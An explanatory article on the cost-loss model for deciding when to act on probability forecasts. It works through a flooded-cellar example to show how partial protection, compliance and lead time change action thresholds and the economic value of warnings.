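# When to act on a forecast if protection is partial and takes time, and what early warnings are then worth

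## The basic rule for acting on a probability forecast

People decide whether to protect themselves against floods, frost and storms using forecasts that may be wrong. Protection costs something every time, and often the harm doesn't occur. The cost-loss model, which meteorologists developed in the twentieth century, is the simplest mathematical description of this choice. It gives the probability above which protection is worth its cost, and measures how valuable a set of forecasts is to a particular user.

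A shopkeeper keeps stock in a cellar beside a river. On Tuesday morning the flood service puts the chance of water in the cellar on Wednesday morning at 25%. Hiring helpers to carry the stock upstairs would cost €500, whether or not the flood happens. This is the cost (C) in the model. If the stock stays in the cellar and the water comes in, the shopkeeper loses €5,000, which is the loss (L). The lead time is the 24 hours between the forecast and the flood. The base rate (s) is how often the event happens in the long run; suppose that in the wet season the river gets into this cellar on one day in thirty.

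### When acting pays

If the shopkeeper moves the stock, the expense is C for certain. If the stock stays, the expense is L with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p, which makes pL on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. In this basic model it is also the action threshold, the forecast probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. For the cellar it is 500/5,000, or 10%. At a forecast of 25%, leaving the stock has an expected cost of €1,250, compared with €500 for moving it, so the shopkeeper should hire the helpers. At a forecast of 6%, the expected cost of leaving the stock falls to €300, so the shopkeeper should leave it where it is.

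A correct decision will often look like a mistake afterwards. When the shopkeeper acts on a 25% forecast, the cellar stays dry three times out of four, and the €500 is spent for no benefit. For forecasts just above 10%, that happens nearly nine times out of ten.

Low thresholds like this one seem to be common. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson collected cost-loss ratios from studies of real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The studies are few, but they fit the general expectation that people mostly consider protection when it is cheap compared with the damage.

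*Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* (Wilks) traces the model to J. C. Thompson in 1950. Gringorten published an equivalent model the same year, and Ångström and Bilham had both worked out something similar for yes-or-no forecasts in 1922. Thompson and Glenn Brier derived the model formally in 1955. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) restates their result, which is that a user should protect when p is above C/L, should not protect when it is below, and can do either when the two are equal. Glahn (2004) counts their work among the landmark papers of the period. From the 1960s, Allan Murphy used the rule to connect the accuracy of forecasts with their usefulness.

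The calculation uses the 25% as stated, which is safe only if the forecast is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the event happens. About a quarter of the days with a 25% forecast should then bring a flood. If the record shows floods on only 8% of those days, the shopkeeper should read "25%" as 8% and leave the stock where it is. Richardson recommends this correction for any forecasts with known biases. It requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which is easy to get for daily rain (Wilks cites about 12,000 US rain forecasts from a single half-year) but much harder for a flood that comes once in a decade.

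Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A service that announced a chance of one in thirty every day would be perfectly calibrated for the cellar, but the shopkeeper would never act differently because of it.

### What a set of forecasts is worth

The value of a series of forecasts depends on the decisions they lead to. Any forecast above the shopkeeper's threshold counts as a warning, so each day has one of four outcomes, depending on whether there was a warning and whether there was a flood. The table gives an invented record for 300 wet-season days, ten of them with floods.

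| Outcome | Warning? | Flood? | Expense each time | Number of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | €500 | 8 |
| False alarm | Yes | No | €500 | 22 |
| Miss | No | Yes | €5,000 | 2 |
| Correct rejection | No | No | €0 | 268 |

The shopkeeper pays for 30 moves and two floods, €25,000 in all. With perfect forecasts, the shopkeeper would move the stock only on the ten flood days and pay €5,000. With no forecasts, the shopkeeper can't tell which days are riskier, so the only choices are to move the stock every day, which costs €150,000, or never to move it, which costs €50,000.

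Relative economic value is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a real forecast achieves:

V = (E_baseline − E_forecast) / (E_baseline − E_perfect)

E is the average expense per occasion. For the real forecast, it is C times the number of hits and false alarms, plus L times the number of misses, all divided by the number of occasions. For a perfect forecast, it is sC. The baseline is the smaller of C (always act) and sL (never act). For the cellar, V = (50,000 − 25,000) / (50,000 − 5,000), or about 0.56. V is 1 if the forecasts save as much as perfect ones would, and 0 if they save nothing over the baseline.

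Anyone who knows the base rate can already pick the cheaper of the two fixed policies, so a forecast should be valued only for what it saves beyond that. Suppose a worse flood service has 4 hits, 6 misses and 46 false alarms over the same 300 days. Following it costs the shopkeeper €55,000, which is 66% of the possible savings when measured against always acting. But the shopkeeper would have spent only €50,000 by ignoring the service and leaving the stock in the cellar all season, so the service's relative economic value is about −0.11. Palmer and Richardson (2014) advise in *Decisions, decisions…!* that the user should go by the base rate in such a case.

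According to Wilks, Murphy appears to have been the first to define such a measure, in 1977, and hardly anyone used it until Richardson and Wilks separately rediscovered it more than twenty years later. An early version of Richardson's work appears in a European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) technical memorandum, *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998). The measure is now standard. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same baseline for road ice, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies the measure to forecasts of extreme rain over the next six hours.

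Published values are often higher than what a user would actually get. Many forecasts come from an ensemble, a set of model runs that differ slightly from one another, and the forecast probability is the share of runs in which the event occurs. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, explains the usual procedure, which is to compute the value at every possible probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and report the highest. This gives the potential value, roughly what the user would get if the forecasts were recalibrated as well as possible. It can never fall below zero, because the thresholds include "always act" and "never act". But a shopkeeper who applies a 10% threshold to badly calibrated forecasts can get a negative value.

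### Why the value peaks at the base rate

The same forecasts can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another. To see why, let H be the hit rate, the share of floods that came with a warning (8 of 10, or 0.8 in the table), and F the false alarm rate, the share of dry days that had a warning (22 of 290, or 0.076). Putting H and F into the definition of V gives a formula for each of the two baselines.

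If C/L is at or above s, so that never acting is the baseline:

V = H − F × [(1 − s)/s] × [(C/L)/(1 − C/L)]

If C/L is at or below s, so that always acting is the baseline:

V = 1 − F − (1 − H) × [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − C/L)/(C/L)]

V is highest when C/L equals the base rate s, where both formulas give H − F. As C/L rises above s, V falls because false alarms become more expensive relative to the floods that the warnings catch. V also falls as C/L drops below s, because misses become more expensive relative to the small cost of acting every day. The warnings have a value of 0.56 to the shopkeeper, but a neighbour with a cost-loss ratio of one in thirty would get 0.72 from them. Because V peaks at the base rate for any fixed warning threshold, it also peaks there when each user picks the best threshold.

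When C/L equals s, always acting and never acting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them and a forecast can add the most value. A forecast adds less when protection costs almost nothing, because the user should protect every time anyway, or when it costs nearly as much as the damage, because protecting then saves little.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined ECMWF's single-run forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day, made five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. Ensemble probabilities are useful over a wider range of ratios. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), single forecasts of unusual warmth one day ahead had positive value for cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56,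 compared with 0.01 to 0.71 for the ensemble.

For rare events, forecasts are most valuable to users with low cost-loss ratios, and average scores can hide this. Murphy showed in 1966 that the Brier skill score, a common measure of probability forecasts, equals the average value over users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios. For rain above 20 mm in a day, which had a base rate of 0.02, Richardson found a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but the users who benefited most could get a value of about 0.6. Those users have low cost-loss ratios, like the ones in the studies of raisins and orchards.

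These differences are also the main argument for publishing probabilities instead of yes-or-no warnings. A forecaster who issues yes-or-no warnings in effect chooses the threshold for users without knowing their costs. Wilks made up a set of calibrated forecasts for an event with a base rate of 0.3. Without forecasts, a user with the shopkeeper's costs would protect every day, at €500 a day. If the forecaster warns only when the probability is at least 50%, following the warnings costs this user more, an average of €590 a day. If the user instead sees the probabilities and applies a threshold of 10%, the average falls to €355.

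### What the rule takes for granted

The rule suits a user who is what economists call risk-neutral, meaning one who wants the lowest average expense over many occasions and does not mind how much the expense varies between them. Many people are not risk-neutral. Carter notes that a business with little capital, which a short run of bad losses could ruin, would generally protect more often than the rule calls for.

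Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows how much caution can change the best warning rate. One example has the same ratios as the cellar: C/L of 0.1 and a base rate of one in thirty, with daily forecasts for a month. The average total expense for the month was lowest when the forecaster warned on 8% of the event-free days. To minimise the total that the user has only a 1% chance of exceeding, the forecaster had to warn on 23% of them. With the shopkeeper's €5,000 loss, Stephenson's formulas show that this raises the average monthly expense from about €4,070 to about €4,960, when never acting would cost €5,000. The cautious user gives up nearly all of the average saving to make a ruinous month less likely, which may well be sensible for a small shop.

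The model also makes two assumptions about the protective action, and both are often false. One is that the action avoids the whole loss. In the example, spending €500 saves every item in the cellar, and damp walls and lost trading days are left out. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) surveyed American farms and businesses and estimated weather losses of $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warnings could avert $5.3 billion. When protection is partial, the same spending prevents less loss, so the probability needed to justify acting is higher.

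The other assumption is that the action works whenever it starts. The rule p > C/L doesn't include lead time, so a 25% forecast leads to the same decision whether it is issued a day or ten minutes ahead, even though ten minutes is too short to empty a cellar.

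## Actions that avoid only part of the loss

Suppose the shopkeeper's cellar also holds a boiler that the helpers can't move and that would cost €3,000 to replace after a flood. The total loss L is now €8,000, and moving the stock avoids €5,000 of it. The effectiveness (e) of an action is the fraction of L that it avoids, here 0.625. The avoidable loss is eL, and the residual loss, which the user suffers even after acting, is (1 − e)L.

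Someone who acts pays C for certain and also suffers the residual loss if the event happens, an average of C + p(1 − e)L. Not acting still costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or equivalently p > C/(eL).

The action threshold is the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss. For the shopkeeper this is still 500/5,000, or 10%, because the flood ruins the boiler whether or not the stock is upstairs. Dividing by the total loss would give about 6%, and the shopkeeper would hire helpers on some days when their fee is more than the expected saving. If the helpers could carry up only €2,000 worth of stock for the same fee, the threshold would rise to 25%.

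The table shows how the threshold changes with effectiveness for an action that costs 10 when the event costs 100. The last column gives the number of false alarms that the net saving from one hit can cover, (eL − C)/C.

| Effectiveness | Avoidable loss | Action threshold | False alarms that one hit pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 12.5% | 7 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
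| 0.2 | 20 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100% | 0 |

At an effectiveness of 0.1, the user can at best break even by acting, and only when the event is certain. At lower effectiveness, acting always costs more than it saves, so better forecasts can't help.

### Where the generalised model came from

Allan Murphy extended the cost-loss model to cover protection that reduces the loss without eliminating it. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (2021), trace this extension to his 1976 paper. In 1985 Murphy published another paper, on a generalised model of the cost-loss situation.

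Later authors use different names for the same quantities. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, split the flood loss into an avoidable and an unavoidable part, adapting a version by Zhu and colleagues (2002). The unavoidable part appears on both sides of their inequality and cancels. Ambühl (2008), in *Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria*, adds a "residual disaster cost" to the expense of a hit and assumes that it is much smaller than L. Without that assumption, C and the residual cost together must be less than L. NOAA's page *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* uses "mitigated loss" for what users pay if they act and the event then happens. It sets this equal to C for simplicity, which again assumes complete protection.

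Richardson gives the most general form, in which each of the four outcomes has its own expense:

threshold = (false alarm − correct rejection) / [(false alarm − correct rejection) + (miss − hit)]

With an effectiveness of 0.4, the expenses from the table are 10 for a false alarm, 0 for a correct rejection, 100 for a miss and 70 for a hit. The formula gives 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, as before. The formula also covers actions that cost more when the event does not occur. Suppose the shopkeeper has to close for the day to move the stock and loses €200 of trade. The shop would have closed anyway on a flood day, so the €200 is an extra expense only for a false alarm, and it raises the threshold from 10% to about 13%.

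### Working back from behaviour to the avoidable loss

The avoidable loss is often hard to measure, so Howard and colleagues inferred it from the probability at which firms start to act. If a firm starts to act at probability p, at a cost of C, its avoidable loss should be about C/p. They surveyed nearly 500 firms in and near Dallas–Fort Worth in 2019 about what they would do at different tornado probabilities. A focus group had ranked the responses from 1 (most passive) to 10 (most active), and a firm counted as active if its chosen responses averaged above 5. The share of active firms was 19% at a tornado probability of 25%, 51% at 50%, 64% at 75% and 84% at 100%. Responding cost about $12,900 on average, which implies an avoidable loss of about $52,000 for firms that start to act at 25% and $12,900 for those that act only when a tornado is certain.

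These dollar figures are weak evidence. The probabilities referred to a tornado within 7.5 km, and Howard and colleagues assume elsewhere that such a tornado has only a 1 in 68 chance of striking a particular firm. If the firms had understood the forecasts that way, the same behaviour would imply an avoidable loss 68 times as large, about $3.5 million for those acting at 25%. Firms also take shelter to protect people, and a property loss doesn't include that benefit. The survey is better evidence of how widely firms differ in the probability they require before acting. The 16% that stayed passive even at 100% may have thought that acting would cost more than it saved, as in the last row of the table.

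### When partial protection makes forecasts more useful

Partial protection also changes how much money a set of forecasts saves. At a forecast probability p, acting saves an average of peL − C compared with not acting. A user with calibrated forecasts acts only when this is positive. A user who knows only the base rate makes the same comparison once, with s in place of p, and then always acts or never does. The benefit of the forecasts per occasion is therefore

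B = mean of max(0, peL − C) − max(0, seL − C),

where the mean is over all the forecasts issued. This is a special case of a formula that Wilks gives for any number of actions and events.

For example, a calibrated forecast might give a 70% chance on a quarter of occasions and a 10% chance on the rest, so the base rate is 25%. As before, C is 10 and L is 100.

| Effectiveness | Action threshold | Average expense without forecasts | Average expense with forecasts | Benefit | Relative economic value |
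|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 25 | 20.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25 | 24 | 1 | 0.4 |

The benefit is largest at an effectiveness of 0.4, where C/(eL) equals the base rate. Below 0.4, a user without forecasts would never act. Forecasts then help by identifying the days when acting is worthwhile, but they save less on those days as protection weakens.

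With more effective protection, a user without forecasts would always act, and forecasts help by showing when not to. Because the mean of calibrated forecasts is the base rate, B simplifies to the mean of max(0, C − peL). This is the average cost saved by not acting on low-risk days, minus the expected loss that acting would have prevented. The weaker the protection, the less the user gives up by not acting. When protection is complete, a 10% chance is just enough to justify acting, so the forecasts in the example save nothing.

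Partial protection can therefore raise the benefit of forecasts for people who would otherwise always act, but it lowers the benefit for people who would otherwise never act. The first group are still worse off than with complete protection. In the table, their average expense with forecasts rises from 10 to 20.5 as effectiveness falls from 1 to 0.4, but their expense without forecasts rises faster.

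The increase also depends on the forecasts being imperfect. With perfect forecasts, a user who would otherwise always act saves C on every occasion without an event, however effective the action is. In the example, perfect forecasts are worth 7.5 per occasion at every effectiveness from 0.4 to 1.

### High relative value, little money

Relative economic value can be a misleading guide to how much money forecasts save. In the table, it is twice as high at an effectiveness of 0.2 as at 0.8, yet the forecasts save less, 1 per occasion compared with 1.5. This happens because even perfect forecasts save little when protection is weak.

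Richardson shows that the formulas for relative economic value, V, still hold when protection is partial, with C/(eL) in place of C/L. The residual loss has no effect on V because it adds the same amount to the expense in the baseline, with real forecasts and with perfect ones. In the 300-day record of the shopkeeper's cellar, the warnings saved €25,000 and V was 0.56. Suppose each of the ten floods also did €45,000 of damage to the building, which no one could prevent. The warnings would still save €25,000 and V would still be 0.56, but the saving would be 5% of the €500,000 that floods would cost over the season without warnings.

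Verkade and Werner convert relative value (V) to money by starting from the expected annual damage without warnings and subtracting V times the reduction that perfect warnings would achieve. Even with perfect warnings, people pay for their response and suffer the unavoidable damage in every flood. The baseline is always "never act", because the floods they consider are so rare that protecting all the time would make no sense for most users.

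### Choosing between partial actions

People can often choose between a cheap action that helps a little and an expensive one that helps a lot. Suppose a flood would cause a loss of 100. Carrying only the most valuable stock upstairs costs 3 and avoids 30 of that loss, while emptying the whole cellar costs 20 and avoids 80. The table gives the average expense of each choice.

| Flood probability | Do nothing | Move the most valuable stock | Empty the cellar |
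|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **5** | 6.5 | 21 |
| 20% | 20 | **17** | 24 |
| 30% | 30 | **24** | 26 |
| 50% | 50 | 38 | **30** |

Moving the valuable stock beats doing nothing when the forecast probability is above 3/30, or 10%. Emptying the cellar beats doing nothing above 20/80, or 25%. For someone who could do either, emptying the cellar is better only above 17/50, or 34%, because it costs 17 more than moving the valuable stock and avoids 50 more in losses. Moving the valuable stock is therefore best from 10% to 34%.

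An action can be better than doing nothing and still never be the best choice. If a third option cost 12 and avoided 50, it would beat doing nothing at probabilities above 24%. But choosing it over the smallest job would cost an extra 9 and avoid an extra 20, which is worthwhile only above 45%, where emptying the cellar is already better.

Adding a cheap option can also make forecasts less valuable. Suppose the forecasts are the same as before, 70% on a quarter of occasions and 10% on the rest. If emptying the cellar is the only possible action, the average expense is 25 without forecasts and 16 with them, a benefit of 9. If the shopkeeper can also move just the valuable stock, doing so every time lowers the average expense without forecasts to 20.5. The expense with forecasts stays at 16, so the benefit falls to 4.5. A study that leaves out the cheap option would therefore overestimate the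 benefit by a factor of two.

The two jobs have thresholds of 10% and 34%, so the shopkeeper can't decide when to do each one from a single yes-or-no warning. The shopkeeper needs either the probability itself or at least two levels of warning.

### When protection might fail

So far e has been a known number, but in practice a pump may break down, or the helpers may arrive late and save less. The threshold is then C divided by the mean avoidable loss given that the event happens. If an action that costs 10 is equally likely to avoid 80 or 20 of a loss of 100, the mean is 50 and the threshold is 20%. Averaging the two separate thresholds, 12.5% and 50%, would give 31%, which is too high.

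The threshold should use the mean of the product eL rather than the product of the two means, because protection often fails in the worst events. Suppose a flood barrier costs 10 to put up. Nine floods in ten are shallow and would each cause a loss of 50, all of which the barrier prevents. The tenth is deep and goes over the barrier, causing the full loss of 550. The barrier therefore avoids an average loss of 45, and the threshold is 10/45, or 22%. Multiplying the average loss of 100 by the average effectiveness of 0.9 would wrongly give an avoidable loss of 90 and a threshold of 11%.

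A higher chance of flooding can then make the barrier less worth putting up. With a 30% chance of a shallow flood and no chance of a deep one, the barrier avoids an average loss of 15 and costs 10. With a 15% chance of a shallow flood and a 25% chance of a deep one, the total chance of flooding rises to 40%, but the barrier avoids an average loss of only 7.5. The user should leave the barrier in storage and look for an action that works in deep floods, such as moving things to higher ground.

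Stephenson's finding that people who worry about extreme losses should accept more warnings assumes complete protection. With the barrier, the worst outcome is paying for it and having a deep flood anyway, for a total of 560 instead of 550 without the barrier. A user who mainly fears that outcome has a reason to act less often.

### When people don't respond

A warning also prevents only part of the loss when some people ignore it, but this affects the threshold differently than partial protection does. Compare two towns where protection costs each household 10 and a flood costs each household 100. In the first, every household responds to a warning and avoids 40% of its loss. In the second, 40% of households respond and avoid their entire loss. Warnings prevent the same share of the damage in both towns. But if the forecast chance of a flood is 20%, the first town spends an average of 10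 per household to avoid an expected loss of 8, while the second spends 4 to avoid the same expected loss.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add to the cost-loss model a compliance rate q, the probability that someone who receives a warning acts on it. They assume that acting prevents the whole loss. The expected expense after a warning is then qC + (1 − q)pL, which is q(pL − C) less than without one. This saving is positive whenever p is above C/L, for any q above 0. If q is constant and only those who respond pay C, the best warning threshold therefore stays at C/L, and the benefit over no protection is q times what it would be with full compliance. If acting prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the saving is q(peL − C) and the threshold is C/(eL).

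The result changes if some of the cost doesn't depend on how many people respond. An authority may have to open shelters or close roads whenever it warns. If this costs K per household, the threshold becomes C/(eL) + K/(qeL), so low compliance raises it. In the second town, a fixed cost of 2 per household would raise the threshold from 10% to 15%.

Estimates of flood damage often combine compliance and effectiveness in one number. Verkade and Werner calculate the damage avoided by multiplying the most that warnings could prevent by four factors: the probability that a forecast comes in time, the share of residents available to respond, the share of them who do respond, and the share who respond effectively. Under the UK environment department's targets, the product of these factors is about 0.5. If households that do nothing pay nothing, the shares for availability and response reduce the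 cost as well as the damage avoided, so they shouldn't affect the threshold. An analyst who applied the whole factor of 0.5 to the avoidable loss, but still counted the cost of a full response, would double the threshold.

Compliance may also depend on the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event follows. Ambühl distinguishes this from the false alarm rate F, the share of non-events that had a warning. In the shopkeeper's record, F was only 7.6% of dry days, but the false alarm ratio was 73%, or 22 of the 30 warnings. People who get warnings like these may stop acting on them, even though the threshold for issuing them was right for someone who always acts.

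Roulston and Smith first consider a simple case in which forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the compliance rate equals the warning threshold, so that half of people respond if the forecaster warns at 50%. When protection is very cheap, the aim is to protect people in as many events as possible. With a threshold w, the share of events that come with a warning is 1 − w², and a share w of people respond, so the forecaster should maximise w(1 − w²). The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, even though C/L is close to zero. With the shopkeeper's cost-loss ratio of 0.1, their formula gives 59%.

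Those assumptions make people very intolerant of false alarms. In a more general version, Roulston and Smith set the compliance rate to w raised to a power λ, where a larger λ means less tolerance, and they let high forecast probabilities be rarer than low ones. For a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the largest gain comes when λ is about 0.2 and high probabilities are common. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average expense by more than half. The higher threshold leaves about 9% of events without a warning but raises compliance from 40% to 79%. The largest possible cut in expense is about 30% for a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and small for a ratio of 0.5.

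The gain is much smaller for rare events and very intolerant users. At the time, the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%, which looks far too high for users with low cost-loss ratios. Roulston and Smith suggest imperfect compliance as a possible justification, but it is a weak one. Severe weather is rare, and λ might have to be more than 3 for 60% to be the best threshold. Fewer than a quarter of people would then respond even to a 60% warning, and the high threshold would reduce the average expense by less than 5%.

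This model assumes a particular relationship between false alarms and compliance, and Roulston and Smith say the real relationship is poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours or react mainly to the last few warnings, in which case the best threshold would change over time. Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish honest probabilities and leave the decision to users, because a forecaster who issues a yes-or-no warning has to guess how many false alarms users will tolerate as well as what their costs are.

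People may not use published probabilities well. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who don't know how good the forecasts are and learn from experience whether to rely on them. These users get less relative value than the standard model predicts, and the shortfall is greatest for intermediate cost-loss ratios and forecasts of intermediate skill. Partial protection may make this problem more common, because it raises the ratio of cost to avoidable loss and so moves users with cheap protection towards intermediate ratios.

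## Actions that must start before a deadline

Moving the shopkeeper's stock takes time as well as money. Suppose the shopkeeper needs an hour to see a forecast and decide, the helpers need two hours to arrive, and carrying everything upstairs takes five more. The required lead time, the time an action needs to have its full effect, is then eight hours. If the flood service issues its forecast ten hours before the water comes in, the helpers finish with two hours to spare. If the forecast comes only six hours ahead, they have three hours to carry, and some of the stock stays in the cellar.

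### Where the time goes

Forecasters need time to collect observations and run their models, so some of the time before a flood has passed by the time anyone sees a forecast. Lead time usually means the time that remains once the forecast is available. Some studies, including *Risk-Based Evaluation of Flood Warning and Preparedness Systems* (Haimes, Li and colleagues, 1996), count from the last observation instead, so people who receive those warnings have somewhat less time than the stated figure.

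The response then has several parts that each take time. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), which deals with systems that may tip abruptly into a different state, separates the time needed to reach a decision from the time needed to carry out the action before it starts to work. *Pre-evacuation Time Estimation Based Emergency Evacuation Simulation in Urban Residential Communities* similarly separates pre-evacuation time, from receiving a warning to setting off, from movement time, from setting off to reaching safety. Knowing which part is longest is useful because a measure may shorten only one of them. Wider exits, for example, reduce movement time but not the time a household takes to decide to leave.

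### The effectiveness curve

The effectiveness curve, e(t), gives the fraction of the loss that an action avoids if it starts t hours before the event. In the examples below, people act as soon as the forecast appears, so t equals the lead time. If the decision takes an hour, t is one hour less than the lead time.

The simplest curve is a step. Closing a flood gate that takes four hours to shut might avoid 80% of the loss if work starts at least four hours before the flood, and none if it starts later, because a half-closed gate lets the water in. The action threshold is therefore C/(0.8L) while at least four hours remain, and after that the work is not worth starting even if the flood is certain.

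Other actions gradually lose effectiveness as the event gets closer, so the threshold for acting, C/(e(t)L), rises. The table shows this for an action that costs 5 and an event that would cause a loss of 100.

| Start before the event | Effectiveness | Avoidable loss | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0.8 | 80 | 6.25% |
| 24 hours | 0.5 | 50 | 10% |
| 6 hours | 0.1 | 10 | 50% |

A 20% forecast therefore justifies acting 48 or 24 hours ahead, but not 6 hours ahead.

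How much protection a half-finished job provides depends on the work. Helpers who carry the most valuable stock first will save more than half the stock's total value in half the time. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* (Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2019) models workers who build a square ring of sandbags around as much of an area as they can. The area inside grows with the square of the ring's length, so in half the time they protect only a quarter of the area.

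The cost can also depend on the lead time. If the shopkeeper's helpers charge a flat €500 and have time to save only half of the €5,000 of stock, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. If they charge by the hour, the cost and the avoided loss both halve, and the threshold stays at 10%. Starting early can cost more, because a shop that closes two days ahead loses an extra day's trade. If acting 48 hours ahead cost 10 instead of 5 in the table, the threshold would be 12.5%, higher than at 24 hours.

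### Choosing one lead time

Forecasts usually improve as an event approaches, but protection started later is less effective. Suppose a user must choose one lead time and decide whether to act based on the forecast issued then, and cannot wait for a later one. The event has a base rate of 5%, and L and C are still 100 and 5. The forecasts are calibrated and give either a zero chance or the probability shown in the table. The other figures in the table are averages per occasion.

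| Lead time | Effectiveness | Forecast when not zero | Share of occasions with action | Loss avoided | Spending | Benefit | Benefit with complete protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.8 | 10% | 50% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 48 hours | 0.8 | 25% | 20% | 4.0 | 1.0 | **3.0** | 4.0 |
| 24 hours | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 hours | 0.1 | 100% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **4.75** |

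The 48-hour forecasts are the most useful. A user who acts on them instead of the 96-hour forecasts spends 1.5 less on false alarms and is protected just as well. Waiting for the 24-hour forecasts reduces that spending by another 0.5, but it also reduces the loss avoided by 1.5. If protection were complete at every lead time, acting late would not reduce the loss avoided, and the 6-hour forecasts would be best.

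Relative economic value is again a poor guide to the money saved. It compares a forecast with a perfect one at the same lead time and effectiveness. It rises from 0.4 at 96 hours to 0.8 at 48, 0.89 at 24 and 1 at 6, but the money saved is smallest at 6 hours.

In the baseline, the "always act" policy should have the highest effectiveness on the curve, 0.8 here, at every lead time, because someone who protects every time doesn't depend on a forecast and can start as early as necessary. This makes no difference in the example, because always acting would cost 5 to avoid a loss of 4. But if the action cost only 3, always acting would save 1 per occasion, while perfect 6-hour forecasts would save 0.35, so the user would do better to protect every time.

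### Longer warnings and faster preparation

Extra lead time is worth the most when it lets the user start the action before its deadline. Suppose the action in the example avoids 80% of the loss if it starts at least 36 hours ahead, and none of it otherwise. The 24-hour forecasts are then worth nothing. Forecasts of the same quality would still be worth nothing if issued 30 hours ahead, but would be worth 3.5 per occasion if issued 36 or more hours ahead.

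The user could get the same benefit by preparing faster. Storing equipment on site might cut the required lead time from 36 hours to 24, which would let the user act on the 24-hour forecasts, worth 3.5. Otherwise, the user has to rely on the 48-hour forecasts, which are worth 3.0. To make these worth 3.5 too, forecasters would have to raise their non-zero probability from 25% to 50%, which would cut false alarms from three per hit to one. Until then, faster preparation is worth buying if it costs less than 0.5 per occasion.

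Bischiniotis and colleagues found the same substitution using almost eight years of daily forecasts for a river cell at Akokoro, Uganda, and an imaginary area that workers protect with sandbags. For small floods, workers needed about four days to enclose the whole area, and acting four or five days ahead gave the best results. For medium floods, both the time needed and the best lead time were seven days. When workers could place unlimited sandbags in a day, the best lead time fell to one day, where the forecasts were most accurate. For the biggest floods, the budget also limited protection to at most 30% of the area, and acting on the warnings often cost more than ignoring them.

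The exact days matter less than the pattern, because the study had only 21 small floods and 16 medium ones. Even to get that many, it had to count the highest 20% of modelled river flows as small floods, far more than would flood a real town. The study also defines "relative economic value" as the share of total no-warning losses that the system avoids, so its values aren't comparable with V.

### Uncertain delays and arrival times

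People rarely know exactly how long a response will take. Suppose an action avoids 80% of the loss if it finishes in time and none of it otherwise. If the action is equally likely to need 12 or 36 hours, the average is 24 hours, but a 24-hour warning is long enough only half the time. That warning therefore avoids 40% of the loss on average, while planning with the average response time would wrongly give 80%.

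Differences between households have a similar effect. *Public Warning and Outreach to Reduce Pre-Evacuation Delay* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 197 households in Liulimiao Town, Beijing, after the flash flood of July 2025. Of the departures, 42.6% came within 15 minutes, but 20.8% took more than two hours. If each household then needed ten minutes to reach safety, a warning 25 minutes ahead would get about 43% of them out in time, and a warning 130 minutes ahead about 79%. The share of the town that reaches safety therefore rises gradually with warning time, even though each household either gets out in time or doesn't.

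Unlike people who ignore a warning, those who leave too late go to the trouble of evacuating without the benefit, and may be caught on the road. Late departures therefore mean that the hazard must be more likely before a warning is justified. In the survey, households left earlier when the warning was easier to act on and when they were prepared, knew the route and felt capable of leaving. The survey was taken after the event and shows only associations, so it doesn't prove that better warnings or more preparation would have made people leave sooner.

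The time of the event may be uncertain as well. Suppose a forecast gives a probability p₁ that the event will happen after t₁ hours, p₂ that it will happen after t₂ hours, and so on. Acting now pays if

p₁e(t₁) + p₂e(t₂) + … > C/L.

A user faces a 20% chance of an event in the next two days, with a C/L of 0.05 and the effectiveness curve from the first table. If the event would come in 48 hours, acting now costs 5 and avoids an average loss of 16. If it would come in 6 hours, acting avoids only 2 and isn't worthwhile. If both times are equally likely, acting avoids 9. The total probability is 20% in all three cases, so the user also needs to know when the event might happen to decide well.

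A more precise forecast of arrival time lets an agency issue its warning later. Suppose an evacuation takes 12 hours and a flood should arrive in about 30. If the forecast is accurate to within 2 hours, the agency can wait 16 hours before starting the evacuation and still finish before the earliest possible arrival. If the error could be 10 hours, it can wait only 8 hours.

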